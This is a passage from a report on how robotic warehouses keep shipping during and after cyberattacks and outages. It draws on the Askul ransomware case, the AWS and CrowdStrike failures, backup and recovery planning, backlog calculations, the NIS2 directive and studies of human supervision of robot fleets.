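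An earlier AWS outage, in December 2021, also stopped Amazon's deliveries during the busiest season. Multichannel Merchant's *AWS Outage Plays Havoc, Delays Peak Deliveries*, citing The Verge, reported that entire fulfilment centres shut down and that truck drivers used pen and paper to drop off and collect loads. Soper (2021) described idle vans and drivers who had lost contact with Amazon.

An attack on a cloud service would probably cause a similarly long recovery and leave staff idle, but it might leave the data in a different state. During the outage, customers who kept copies of their databases in other AWS regions could still use them, although updates to and from the failed region ran late. An intruder with permission to delete records could defeat this protection, because the system may copy the deletions to the other regions.

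### Wrong answers are worse than silence

AWS's customer support site switched to another region as planned but still locked customers out. AWS had designed the site to bypass its account-checking system if that system failed to respond. The system returned invalid answers instead, and the site treated legitimate users as unauthorized.

A fallback that starts when the WMS stops responding won't start if a fault or an attack leaves the WMS running but returning false stock locations. The operator needs some other trigger, such as a rising number of mismatches at the packing benches.

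AWS also had trouble with automatic health checks, which remove faulty equipment from service. The checks ran on new servers before the network settings had arrived, so they marked working equipment as faulty and removed capacity customers needed. Engineers turned off part of the automation, and AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity the checks can remove. A fleet manager that parks any robot flagged as possibly compromised would need a similar limit, or false alarms could stop the whole fleet.

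In FreightWaves' *Warehouses face $100K-hour downtime risk as cloud outages mount*, Brian Kirst, chief operating officer of the WMS maker Synergy Logistics, argues that partial failures can cost more than complete ones because losing one cloud-connected part creates doubt throughout the operation. A Synergy report found that 84% of organisations had suffered a significant disruption within 24 months, and that nearly half had equipment standing idle because of software or connection failures. Downtime cost them $5,000 to $100,000 an hour. Synergy sells a system that keeps working locally when the cloud fails, so it has a commercial interest in high figures, but Kirst's argument about doubt fits what happened to AWS's support site.

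### The CrowdStrike update

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Reuters' *Amazon says AWS cloud service is back to normal after outage* (2025) lists hospitals, banks and airports among the places affected by the CrowdStrike outage, but does not measure its effect on warehouses.

A warehouse's exposure would have depended on which computers ran both Windows and CrowdStrike's software. A crashed WMS server could have stopped the whole site, while a crashed computer at a packing bench could have stopped only that bench. Robots that run on Linux would not have crashed, but the server running their fleet management software might have. Staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, so a site with 200 affected computers and two technicians would have faced a long wait for repairs.

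The CrowdStrike update spread a trusted supplier's mistake widely, and the MIT study's experts feared that an attack through a supplier could spread the same way. CrowdStrike withdrew the update the same day and told customers how to recover. But an attacker using the same channel would try to keep the harmful update in place, and the supplier might need days to find out which of its updates were safe.

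### Ordinary breakdowns in 2026

Robots also fail in everyday operation. In 2026 the Israeli news site ynet, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Walmart's small wheeled robots are often out of service at more than a dozen sites. At Walmart's automated distribution centres, even a build-up of dust can cause stoppages that spread through the operation. About 5% of the robots Symbotic supplies to those centres were under repair at any one time in recent months, down from just under 10% the year before.

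Another fleet seems to break down far less. The Los Angeles Times article *How an army of rolling robots acts as Santa's little helpers* (2026) reports 99.7% uptime for 170 robots on an AutoStore storage grid in Torrance, California. The article doesn't define uptime, but if each robot is unavailable 0.3% of the time, about half a robot is out of action on average, compared with eight or nine in a fleet of the same size with 5% under repair.

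This difference would make sabotage easier to notice at Torrance. If breakdowns there are independent, three or more robots would be down together only about 1.5% of the time, so a manager who saw this would have good reason to investigate. In the other fleet, three extra failures would look like a slightly worse day than usual. Reducing ordinary breakdowns therefore also helps operators detect sabotage.

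### What changes when the failure is deliberate

Backups work well against accidents because two unrelated systems seldom fail together. Suppose that a system and its backup are each unavailable for a share *p* of the time, and that a share *β* of failures disables both. Reliability engineers call *β* the beta factor. Both are then unavailable for a share of roughly

*U* = (1 − *β*)²*p*² + *βp*

With *p* = 0.3%, the result over a year depends almost entirely on *β*:

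| Share of failures that disable both, *β* | Time without either system |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 5 minutes |
| 10% | About 2.7 hours |
| 100% | About 26 hours, the same as having no backup |

Accidents don't target the backup, although software it shares with the main system can still take both down, as at AWS. An attacker has good reason to look for the backup and raise *β*, the share of failures that also disable the backup, towards 100%. The ransomware at Askul reached both the main system and the backup. Surviving accidents is therefore weak evidence that a backup would survive an attack.

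Attackers can also deliberately hide a problem, which doesn't happen in an accident. Andover's detection system failed, but an engineer could see the flames 34 minutes after they started, and AWS's engineers identified their fault in 50 minutes. Askul's intruders, by contrast, went unnoticed for 136 days. The attackers in the French supermarkets switched off the temperature alerts, whereas a faulty heater would have left them on. Testing alarms only against breakdowns doesn't show whether an intruder could silence them.

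Accidents are also easier to end than attacks, because the operator only has to repair the fault. Ocado had used the faulty type of charger only at Andover, so no other site could have the same fire. AWS turned off the flawed address software worldwide until it could fix it. But an intruder who has lost one password may have another and use it to return the day after the robots restart. Recovery times from accidents are therefore optimistic estimates for attacks, because the operator also has to find out how the intruder got in and what else they reached.

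## How operators keep goods moving during and after an attack

A warehouse can run in several degraded modes between normal operation and closing the site. These are planned ways of working at reduced capacity while part of the system is off or not trusted. Operators have to prepare them in advance because, for example, staff can't print a stock list from a server that attackers have encrypted.

### Five fallback levels

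The table lists the levels from least to most disruptive. Operators can combine them, and they usually pair hand picking with a short list of priority goods.

| Fallback | What to prepare | Output reported | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one robot or zone | Zones on the floor map and a way to move dead vehicles by hand | 81–84% with a fifth of the robots gone, in simulation only | A compromised fleet manager |
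| Run on local control | Site software and logins that work without head office or the cloud, and orders downloaded ahead | Suppliers' claims, without figures | A WMS that runs only somewhere else |
| Pick by hand | A recent offline stock list, trolleys, labels and enough people | About 5% of normal sales in Askul's first month | Dense grids that people can't enter |
| Shift orders to another site | The same goods there, spare capacity and separate software | A smaller loss of sales after a typhoon, with no share given | Stock that only one site holds, or software that both sites share |
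| Ship only priority goods | An agreed list, with the goods where people can reach them | Part of Askul's 5% | Priority goods locked inside a halted grid |

Isolating a robot also helps find the cause. If the errors stop when the robot leaves the floor, the fault was probably in that robot. If they continue, the operator should suspect the fleet manager or a system above it, and isolating more robots won't help.

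Under local control, the site's own servers keep running the machines while the links to the office network and the cloud are off. Staff need logins that don't depend on head office's account system, and a way to print address labels without the delivery company's website. A site that downloads the next day's orders every evening has up to a day's work already downloaded, while one that receives each order as the customer places it has almost none.

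The case for local control rests largely on suppliers' own claims. Cimcorp told Robotics 24/7 that separate networks, continuous monitoring and tested recovery procedures help keep a centre working, but gave no figures for how much a centre can ship in this state.

Owners of dense grids would benefit most from local control, since people can't take over the picking. An owner who has both a grid and ordinary shelves could keep a few days' supply of the most important goods on the shelves. This uses more floor space, but workers could still pick those goods if the grid stops.

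### How much people can ship by hand

An offline stock list soon goes out of date. If 2% of a site's locations change every hour, a list that is eight hours old is wrong for

1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15%

of the locations. Exporting the list every hour to a laptop that is not on the network would cost very little and keep the error near 2%.

Walking also takes time. Suppose a picker handles 300 items an hour when robots bring the shelves, and 60 when walking with a trolley. The usual staff would then reach 20% of normal output. Reaching 30% would take one and a half times as many pickers.

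How well a warehouse can pick goods by hand depends as much on the type of storage as on the number of people. Ordinary shelves with aisles are the easiest to pick from. Tall racks served by cranes are harder, because the aisles are sized for the crane and people need lifting equipment to reach the upper levels. Where vehicles normally carry movable shelves to the pickers, people can walk up to the outer shelves in a block but may have to move them to reach the inner ones.

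Askul's experience is a warning against optimistic plans. In its annual securities report of July 2026, Askul describes the process it built for shipping by hand without its logistics system. In the month from 21 October to 20 November 2025, sales in its main business, which supplies workplaces, were 94.5% lower than a year earlier. Trial shipments began on 29 October, so the month had eight days without any. If the sales came evenly over the other 23 days, they ran at

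5.5% × 31 / 23 ≈ 7.4%

of the normal rate. The share of normal work may have been somewhat higher, because sales don't measure the number of boxes and Askul was shipping cheap, heavy goods first.

### Choosing the priority goods

Jiji Press' *Askul to Resume Online Sales in Dec. at Earliest* (2025) reports that the trial shipments covered 37 products, including copy paper and toilet paper. On 12 November Askul planned to widen the list to 237. Paper suits hand picking because it comes in uniform boxes, sells in large quantities and takes up few storage locations.

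Askul gave priority to shipping copy paper and similar goods, which were in demand but earned little. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after paying for the goods, fell by 1.9 percentage points over the year to 22.9%. The company blames this partly on that priority and partly on the price cuts it later used to win customers back.

Askul also had to choose which customers to serve first. The Record's *Japan’s Askul resumes limited online sales 6 weeks after ransomware attack* reports that Askul chose business customers and that Lohaco, its consumer shop, would reopen only after service to businesses was fully restored. Lohaco reopened on 20 January 2026, 93 days after the attack.

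An operator should agree on which goods to ship first before an attack, while there is time to ask customers what they can't do without. Sales figures alone are a poor guide. Askul also supplies clinics and care homes, where a missing box of gloves may matter more than a missing ream of paper.

### When another site can take over

If one of *n* equal sites stops and the others share its orders, each of them has to do

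1 / (*n* − 1)

more work than usual. With ten sites this is 11%, which overtime might cover. With two sites it is 100%, so the second site would have to stand half empty in normal times. The real burden is uneven because a distant centre may not be able to deliver the next day, and some goods may be in only one building.

Askul's *BCP Measures by Distributing the Functions of Distribution Centers* (2023) describes its business continuity plan (BCP) for operating in an emergency. In some regions, Askul placed two of its ten centres in the same delivery area. When a typhoon damaged its Suita centre in 2019, it switched shipments to the one in neighbouring Osaka and kept the loss of sales small.

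The planners planned for floods, strong winds, large power cuts and transport stoppages. The preparations include satellite phones and stocks of water and food, but the description doesn't cover the loss of software that several centres share. In October 2025 ransomware encrypted logistics systems in one data centre, and the ten centres could no longer work together as usual, despite the distance between them.

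### Redundancy that fails all at once

Redundancy means having more than one of something, so that a spare can take over. It is no help in a common-mode failure, which takes out the spare as well. Two sites can share more than their owner realises:

| What the sites share | How one attack stops both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The WMS | Neither site has orders or stock locations | A copy at each site that can run alone |
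| Administrator passwords | One stolen login opens both | Different accounts, each with a second proof of identity |
| Backups | The intruder encrypts or deletes the copies too | At least one copy off the network, with its own login |
| Robot software | The same flaw works at both | Different makers, or updates at different times |
| A supplier's connection | An intruder at the supplier reaches both | Connections that stay closed until site staff open them |

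A second server that copies the first in real time protects against a broken disk, but it also copies encrypted files and false stock locations within seconds. Askul's securities report lists duplicated core systems and real-time backups among the company's existing precautions.

Those precautions may have worked as intended, but they did not keep intruders out of the logistics systems and some internal ones. Askul says in its sustainability report that investigators found no trace of intruders in its core business systems or web shops. It still had a web shop but could not ship customers' orders.

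Full separation is expensive because two sites with different software need separate training and support. It also makes it harder for head office to see their combined stock. It is cheaper to keep the shared WMS and give each site a simple, read-only copy of its own stock and orders. Staff could use the copy to pick by hand, though it wouldn't run the robots.

### Where to cut the network

An operator that follows IEC 62443 would put the office network, the WMS, the machine controls and the safety controllers in different zones, with firewalls that allow only listed connections between them. Orders can pass through an intermediate server, so no office computer connects directly to a conveyor or a fleet manager.

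This limits how far an intruder can spread and gives the operator places to cut the network in an emergency. Askul physically disconnected the infected networks and cut the links between its data centres and its logistics sites, according to the security news site teiss. This was a sensible way to contain the attack, but a warehouse has to stop if the cut separates it from its software.

To keep working while disconnected from outside networks, a site needs to run its warehouse management system (WMS), warehouse control system (WCS) and fleet manager locally. The operator can test this by disconnecting the site during a quiet shift. These tests often reveal forgotten dependencies, such as a label printer that checks a licence over the internet.

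Someone on duty at night also needs the authority to disconnect the networks. If the only manager with that authority is asleep, the ransomware will keep spreading.

Network separation does nothing about false orders, which arrive over the same permitted connection as true ones.

### Backups that survive the attack

Hanamura, in *復旧失敗率74％の現実から学ぶ最新バックアップ戦略*, a set of slides from Panasonic Information Systems, reports that 89% of attacked companies had backups but only 26% managed to restore from them. In 73% of the failures, the main reason was that the attackers had encrypted the backups too. If the 26% refers to companies that had backups, the attackers defeated the backups of

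0.74 × 0.73 ≈ 54%

of them. The slides promote backup products and don't show where the figures come from, so they are weak evidence of the exact rate. Askul's case fits the pattern, and teiss adds that its attackers also deliberately deleted backup files.

An offline backup can be as simple as tapes or disks that staff disconnect after each run. For a robotic warehouse, it should include more than the stock database:

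- the settings of the WCS and the fleet manager
- the robots' maps, closed areas and speed limits
- the approved settings of each safety controller
- label designs and delivery companies' codes.

Without the maps and settings, the operator might recover its stock records in a day and then spend weeks setting up its robots again.

Backups may also be too recent to be safe. Askul's attackers were inside its network for 136 days before they encrypted anything, so a company that kept backups for 30 days would have had only copies made after the break-in, and any of them might contain the attackers' tools.

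After an attack, an operator can reinstall the software from the makers' original copies, however old its backups are, and then load the most recent stock data. That data may be wrong, but staff can check it against the shelves.

### Recovery in order

Operators first need to contain the attack. Askul isolated its network on 19 October, stopped its services and began resetting the passwords of all company accounts. It also set up a headquarters with one group to keep the business running and another to restore the computers. Separate groups are useful because the people rebuilding servers shouldn't also have to decide which customers receive goods.

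Askul took more than a day to contain the attack. On 22 October it discovered that someone had used a stolen login to enter an outside cloud service that stored its customers' enquiries. Askul finished changing the passwords for its main outside services the next day. An operator's emergency list should therefore cover every outside service it uses, including robot suppliers' portals.

Staff should then rebuild the systems on clean machines on a separate network, keeping copies of the infected machines so investigators can work out how the intruder got in. The account system usually has to come first because the other systems rely on it for logins. The WMS can follow, then the WCS, then the fleet manager, so that each has a trustworthy source of orders when it starts.

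Technicians need to check the robots before anyone reconnects them. They can compare each robot's software with the maker's approved version by using a checksum, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. They should also compare the safety controller's settings with the installation record, then put a test object in the robot's path to check that it stops. This test is needed even if the robot navigates normally, because the MiR robot did so with its safeguard switched off.

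Maps and routes need a separate check, because an attacker could remove a closed area or a speed limit from a robot's map without changing its software. Staff can compare the map with the offline copy and send one empty vehicle round the floor at low speed. If the checks take 15 minutes per vehicle, a fleet of 100 needs 25 hours of work, which four technicians could finish in a little over six hours.

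Then people recount the stock. They should start with the items that staff picked by hand, because those records are almost certainly out of date. For the rest, a random sample can show whether a full count is necessary. If 598 random checks find no errors, staff can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of the locations are wrong, by the same calculation as for misassigned boxes.

A robotic storage grid has to be running before anyone can count its stock. If a grid holds 40,000 bins and each of its eight ports can present 100 bins an hour, a full count would take 50 hours, and the grid would ship nothing during that time. Counting a sample of fewer than 800 bins would take less than an hour.

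The last step is to restart in stages, as Askul did by starting with two of its centres. This limits the damage if an intruder still has access and avoids the rush of simultaneous connections that lengthened the AWS outage. In the first days, staff should check more orders than usual against the shop's own copies.

Even a successful restart can take months. Askul reported that its main services returned to their previous level in February 2026, about three and a half months after the attack. Restoring systems and related work cost ¥5.1 billion, and depreciation on idle equipment added ¥1.3 billion. The company also increased its short-term borrowing by ¥26.9 billion to ensure it had enough cash, so a credit line belongs in the continuity plan too.

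### Clearing the backlog

When a site stops, new orders may keep coming in. Suppose it normally receives and completes one day's work per day. For *T* days it works by hand and completes only a share *m* of this. The backlog, in days of normal work, is then

*B* = (1 − *m*)*T*

After the restart, the site runs at *c* times its normal output. One day's worth of new orders still arrives every day, so the backlog shrinks by only *c* − 1 per day. The time needed to clear it is

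*D* = (1 − *m*)*T* / (*c* − 1)

With a five-day outage, 30% of normal output by hand and 115% after the restart, the backlog is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 days of work. Clearing it takes 3.5 / 0.15 ≈ 23 days. The result is very sensitive to the spare capacity:

| Output by hand, *m* | Backlog after 5 days | Days to clear at 105% | Days to clear at 115% | Days to clear at 130% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 days of work | 100 | 33 | 17 |
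| 30% | 3.5 days of work | 70 | 23 | 12 |
| 60% | 2 days of work | 40 | 13 | 7 |

A warehouse that works five days a week can add a Saturday and reach 120% of its normal weekly output. One that already runs day and night has almost no spare capacity, and it may carry a backlog for months after a short outage. Trucks and dock doors can also limit how fast a warehouse catches up, even if the robots could go faster.

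A staged restart adds to the backlog. If the site runs at 70% for five days before it reaches full speed, another 1.5 days of work pile up. The total rises to 5 days of work, which takes 33 days to clear at 115%, not counting the restart itself.

Goods also keep arriving from suppliers. If a site has room for two extra days' deliveries and ships 30% of normal output, it fills up in about 2.9 days (2 / 0.7). The operator has to ask suppliers early to delay deliveries, or incoming pallets will block the aisles that people need for hand picking.

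Hand picking can delay the recovery, because it takes staff away from other work and leaves more stock to recount. Suppose it lengthens the outage by *x* days. Without it the backlog would be *T*, and with it the backlog is (1 − *m*)(*T* + *x*). Hand picking therefore reduces the backlog only if

*x* < *mT* / (1 − *m*)

For *T* = 5 and *m* = 0.3, the limit is about 2.1 days. If *m* is 7.4%, as estimated for Askul, the limit falls to 0.4 days, or less than ten hours. A site with such low output might do better to assign everyone to the recovery, unless customers urgently need particular goods.

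The formula assumes that customers wait, which is reasonable for an outage of a few days and goods that keep. ITmedia's *システムが止まった その1週間、情シスは何をしていたのか？* reports that in 2026 system shutdowns stopped frozen food shipments and taxi dispatch in Japan, and that one company needed a week to recover. The assumption fits the frozen food, which shops still want a week later, but not the taxis, because passengers don't wait that long.

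If half the customers cancel, the backlog in the five-day example falls to 1.75 days of work and the site clears it in 12 days. Cancellations make the warehouse manager's job easier but may be worse for the company. Between 21 February and 20 May 2026, Askul's main business was still selling 11.4% less than a year earlier, although its main services were back to normal. Askul ran the largest sales promotion in its history to win customers back.

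The group's sales fell by ¥80.9 billion to ¥400.2 billion over the financial year. It would normally have sold about ¥59 billion in the 45 days without online ordering, so a rough estimate of the drop based on those days alone was too low.

### Supplier access and drills

Askul's intruders got in through a contractor's account, so continuity planning needs to cover suppliers' access. Trend Micro, which sells security products, suggests that companies ask whether a contractor needs access at all, who provides the computer, which security rules apply to it, and how often someone reviews the contractor's access rights.

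Closing every supplier's account would hamper recovery, because the robot maker's technicians may be the only people who can reinstall the robots' software. The operator can prepare a separate connection for suppliers that stays off until site staff turn it on. It should also agree with each supplier on how quickly help would arrive, since an attack through a supplier could leave dozens of customers needing the same technicians.

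Trend Micro also points out that many companies hold a fire or earthquake drill every year and could do the same for ransomware. Askul practises for disasters, and its sustainability report includes a picture of a drill for transporting relief supplies that the Tokyo government held in August 2025. By then, the attackers had been in Askul's network for about two months.

A useful drill includes measurements. Staff could work from the offline list for half a shift and count the boxes to find the site's actual value of *m*. Technicians could time how long it takes to restore the WMS on spare computers, which helps to estimate *T*. If the hand-picking drill lasts four hours at 30% of normal output, it leaves 2.8 hours of normal work undone, and a site that then runs at 115% catches up in about 19 working hours.

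Drills should also include an unexpected problem, such as a missing manager or a backup that won't open. Askul's recovery plan schedules a review of its continuity plan for the long-term phase, which starts six months after the attack, but other operators can use its experience now.

### What the law requires

The main European law on continuity for operators is the NIS2 Directive of 2022. Member states had to turn it into national law by 17 October 2024, and the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of them the next month for failing to do so fully. Germany's law took effect on 6 December 2025. The directive applies to companies through these national laws, so an operator with sites in several countries may have to follow different dates and registration rules.

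NIS2 applies to companies in listed sectors. Warehousing is not listed, so a distribution centre is covered if the company that runs it is. The list includes postal and courier services and food companies in wholesale distribution, which are generally covered if they have at least 50 staff or if both their turnover and their balance sheet exceed €10 million. Online marketplaces are also listed, but a web shop that sells only its own office supplies may not count as one.

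Companies under NIS2 have to manage their cyber risks in several ways that bear on continuity:

- They need plans for backups, disaster recovery and crisis management.
- They have to consider the security of their direct suppliers.
- They have to use a second proof of identity where appropriate.
- Their managers must approve the measures and oversee them.

After a significant incident, the company must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. For a food wholesaler, national law must set the maximum fine at no less than €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

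NIS2 doesn't set a maximum outage or a minimum output, so a company could comply and still ship nothing for a week. In 2024 the European Union set more detailed rules for some digital businesses, including online marketplaces and cloud providers. These rules could cover the company that hosts a warehouse's WMS. Businesses under the rules must keep backups off the original system's network and far enough away to survive a disaster at the main site, and must regularly test that the backups can be restored. Askul, a Japanese company, had no such duty in Japan, and its backups would probably not have met these rules because they were in the same data centre as the original systems.

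European data protection law applies to many warehouses that NIS2 does not cover, because a warehouse that ships to people's homes holds their names and addresses. The company must be able to restore access to personal data in good time after an incident. It could meet this duty by recovering its address list and still be unable to ship goods.

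## What studies show about human supervision of robot fleets

Most ways to limit an attack depend on a person noticing that something is wrong, working out which part of the site is affected and stopping it. Psychologists and engineers have studied how well people do this kind of work, mostly in factories, vehicles and laboratories, but they have tested very few warehouse workers.

### Who sees what

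Supervisors of robot fleets usually either watch camera feeds from several robots continuously or wait for a robot to raise an alert, according to Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*. Fixing a problem often requires physical work, such as clearing an obstacle, so a remote operator also needs someone on the floor.

Job titles vary between companies, but the work usually divides up like this:

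| Person | What they can see | What they can usually decide |
|---|---|---|
| Floor technician | The robots, shelves and goods themselves, and error codes on a machine | To stop a vehicle, free it, drive it by hand or take it away |
| Control-room or remote operator | Maps, camera pictures and alerts from many robots | To pause or redirect vehicles and send a technician |
| Shift manager | Orders, staffing, truck times and reports from the floor | To stop a zone or the whole site, start hand picking and restart |
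| Security team | Logins, network traffic and software changes, often for several sites | To block an account or cut a connection |

No one person or team sees the whole attack. A technician may find that a station that ordered paper has received a shelf of envelopes, while the security team sees a supplier log in at 3 a.m. Each event has an innocent explanation, and only someone who hears about both is likely to suspect an intruder. The shift manager is the obvious person to tell, as long as the security team knows who is on duty and has a phone number that works when the network is off.

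People outside these four jobs also notice problems. A delivery driver found the flooded stock room at the Intermarché in Gradignan. But drivers can only report odd robot behaviour if they know what is normal. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) describes an evaluation in which floor operators found a delivery robot helpful, while truck drivers felt that it added complexity and delays. Its recommendations include showing people what the robot is doing and training each group for the contact it has with the robots.

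### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument about supervising machines, writing mainly about process plants such as chemical works. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and that automation makes people worse at both jobs.

People can't monitor something effectively for long if it rarely changes. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could do so for only about half an hour. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

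Taking over fails because operators lose skills they don't use, and because a person who has only been watching lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge describes operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 90 metres in a minute, so it makes sense to stop the affected robots first and work out the cause afterwards.

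Operators also need more skill in emergencies than in ordinary work. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most reliable automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's point about hidden failures applies especially well to attacks. Automation can compensate for a fault until it no longer can, and people see nothing unusual in the meantime. If a fleet manager gives a slow robot's jobs to other robots without alerting anyone, output stays steady while an attacker interferes with one vehicle after another. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. In a warehouse, that could mean an alert whenever the fleet manager reassigns many more jobs than usual.

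Unlike a chemical plant, a warehouse can usually stop without a disaster. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. A scanner that halts a vehicle for a pedestrian is an example. Halting a whole site costs much more, so a person normally makes that decision.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. It also found new ones in cloud computing, where low prices can lead developers to bypass company procedures and build less dependable systems.

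### How many robots one person can supervise

In November 2021, DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran an exercise in which two trained commanders took turns directing small ground robots and drones through a mock town. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, estimated the commanders' workload with an algorithm that used sensor readings and a model of visual demand. Only 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates counted as overload, and the commanders completed their missions.

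The commanders gave orders to groups, and software chose suitable robots and planned their routes, much as a fleet manager does. The ratio of one person to 100 robots also does not count the people who kept the robots running. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team in the same programme that needed five roles: a commander, an operator, an engineer responsible for the swarm's health, a field officer and field support staff.

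Robot taxis have a similar ratio in daily service. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The staff answer questions from the cars rather than monitoring them continuously. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of seven companies, including Waymo, told the senator how often their staff step in. Without that figure, outsiders can't work out how busy the 70 people are.

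*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, gives a simple way to calculate it. If each of *N* robots runs for a time *T*ₐ and needs a person for *T*ᵢ of it, the share of time that one operator is busy is

*ρ* = *N* × *T*ᵢ / *T*ₐ

For ten robots, this gave between 8.5% and 30.8%, depending on the task. These figures are averages from tests of one robot at a time, so they don't show how long a robot waits when several need help at once.

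Queueing theory can estimate the wait. Suppose that 100 warehouse robots each need one minute of help every four hours. The operator is busy 42% of the time. If calls come at random and some take longer than others, the average wait in the simplest model is *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) minutes:

| Calls for help | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 42% | 43 seconds |
| Twice as many | 83% | 5 minutes |
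| 2.3 times as many | 96% | 23 minutes |
| Five times as many | More than one person's work | Keeps growing, at first by about one call a minute |

An attacker who doubled the number of nuisance stops would make each robot wait seven times as long. The staffing level that looks efficient on a normal day leaves little spare capacity to handle the extra stops, so a site needs a second person it can call in.

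A sudden increase in fleet size may also make a fleet harder to supervise. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, ran two online studies with 16 and 18 people, who watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips barely changed accuracy. Adding eight or more at once lowered it, while removing eight or more raised it slightly. Some people said they felt panicked when the number grew.

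This mildly supports restarting a fleet in small groups, which also makes sense for technical reasons. The viewers were members of the public, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most of this monitoring while real operators spend their time on new problems. They also doubt that one maximum number of robots per person could hold for all tasks.

### Missing the rare mistake

People may check less carefully when a machine has checked first. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (*Lean back or lean in?*, 2023) asked 42 students to find defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, while the others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly already inspected, with its findings marked.

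The robot marked every defect in the first three rounds of 80 pictures but missed five in the fourth. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students who worked alone found 4.2.

Both groups uncovered almost all of each picture, took their time and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked but paid less attention. A supervisor at a packing bench would also have difficulty noticing this, because a worker who scans every box and glances at every label appears to be doing the job.

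The MIT study of warehouse vulnerabilities cites this experiment as evidence that warehouse workers are less attentive around robots. The experiment tested students at computers, so it makes that claim plausible but doesn't establish it. It also doesn't justify removing the robot's check. The robot found 91 of the 96 defects and the students found an average of 3.3 of the other five, for a total of about 98%. People working alone would have found about 81 defects if they had done as well on the rest as on the five the robot missed.

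A second person can also put less effort into searching. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, ran two experiments with images that imitated breast scans. In each, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with the second person searching after the first. The second person spent significantly less time searching when they could see the first one's marks, but showed no sign of reduced effort when the marks were hidden. Pairs found more targets than people working alone in both experiments, though with hidden marks they also raised more false alarms.

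Airport scanners add pictures of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags so that screeners, who rarely see a real threat, find something more often. A warehouse could similarly put a few misaddressed boxes among those that staff check at the dock, and take them out before the truck leaves. Counting how many the staff find would also give the site its own value of *s*, the share of wrong boxes that staff recognise when they check them, which it needs to decide how many boxes to sample.

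Faking robot faults would be a bad idea. Bainbridge warned against making the computer seem to fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it.

Better alerts may also help. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitored self-driving ground and air vehicles for rare hazards. They reported better awareness and no greater workload with touch signals, with or without a visual display, than with the display alone. These were self-ratings, so they don't show whether people caught more hazards.

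### Manual skill and yearly drills

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. In a warehouse where hand picking reaches 20% of normal output, half an hour of practice in an eight-hour shift would cost

0.5 × 0.8 / 8 = 5%

of the day's work. That is too much for most managers. If each worker practised once in 20 shifts, the cost would fall to 0.25%, and there would always be some people on site who had done it recently.

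Rodríguez García and colleagues heard from a human resources director at a retailer who feared that knowledge of how to run a warehouse would disappear as everything became automated. The director asked what would happen if the site had to go back to manual work. In November 2024, most warehouses of the British supermarket chain Morrisons did return to manual operation after a ransomware attack on the software supplier Blue Yonder disrupted the chain's system for fresh food.

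Another expert said that sites can't often stop work to simulate their emergency measures, so they do it only once a year, and many workers leave within a few months. If workers join at random times and stay for four months, a yearly drill would reach one in three of them, while a drill every four months would reach them all. Temporary staff hired for the Christmas peak would probably still miss the drills, because few managers would schedule one in December.

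The study's interviewees also agreed that workers without enough expertise tend to bypass procedures to fix things quickly, sometimes damaging equipment.

These are the opinions of more than 40 people whom the MIT team chose for their roles at warehouse operators, technology suppliers, research bodies and consultancies. Some of them took part in both an interview and a focus group. The people the team quotes are mostly executives, managers and engineers, so the pickers and technicians who would do the manual work are largely missing. The interviews can't show how many warehouses hold only one drill a year or how much skill their staff have lost. A random survey of sites, with a timed picking test, could answer both questions.

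### Checking when the screens may be wrong

Control-room staff normally see what the WMS and the fleet manager report. If an attacker has changed those systems, a careful operator will carefully read false information. Bainbridge supported a partial solution, which was to wire the most important displays directly to the process and use software only for the details. A cold store can do this with a thermometer on the wall. For robots and boxes, people have to do most of the checking themselves:

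| Check | When it is independent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting boxes at the dock | The counter writes down a number before seeing the expected one | The right number of wrong boxes |
| Walking the floor | The person notes positions before looking at the map | Robots and shelves on the rest of the floor |
| Scanning by hand | The scanner uses a saved list or the shop's own copy of the orders | Everything, if it reads the altered record |
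| Cameras on a separate network | The cameras have their own recorder and logins | What is inside a closed box |

A blank counting sheet matters for the same reason that hidden marks did in Cymek's experiments. Someone who knows the screen shows 412 may stop counting carefully at around 400.

Spot checks on the warehouse floor are likely to catch widespread false position reports but will probably miss a single one. If one of 100 robots reports a false position, a technician who checks ten at random has a 10% chance of checking that robot. If 20 do, the chance of checking at least one of them is about 90%. The technician also has to record the time of each check, because a moving robot will be somewhere else by the time someone compares the notes with the log.

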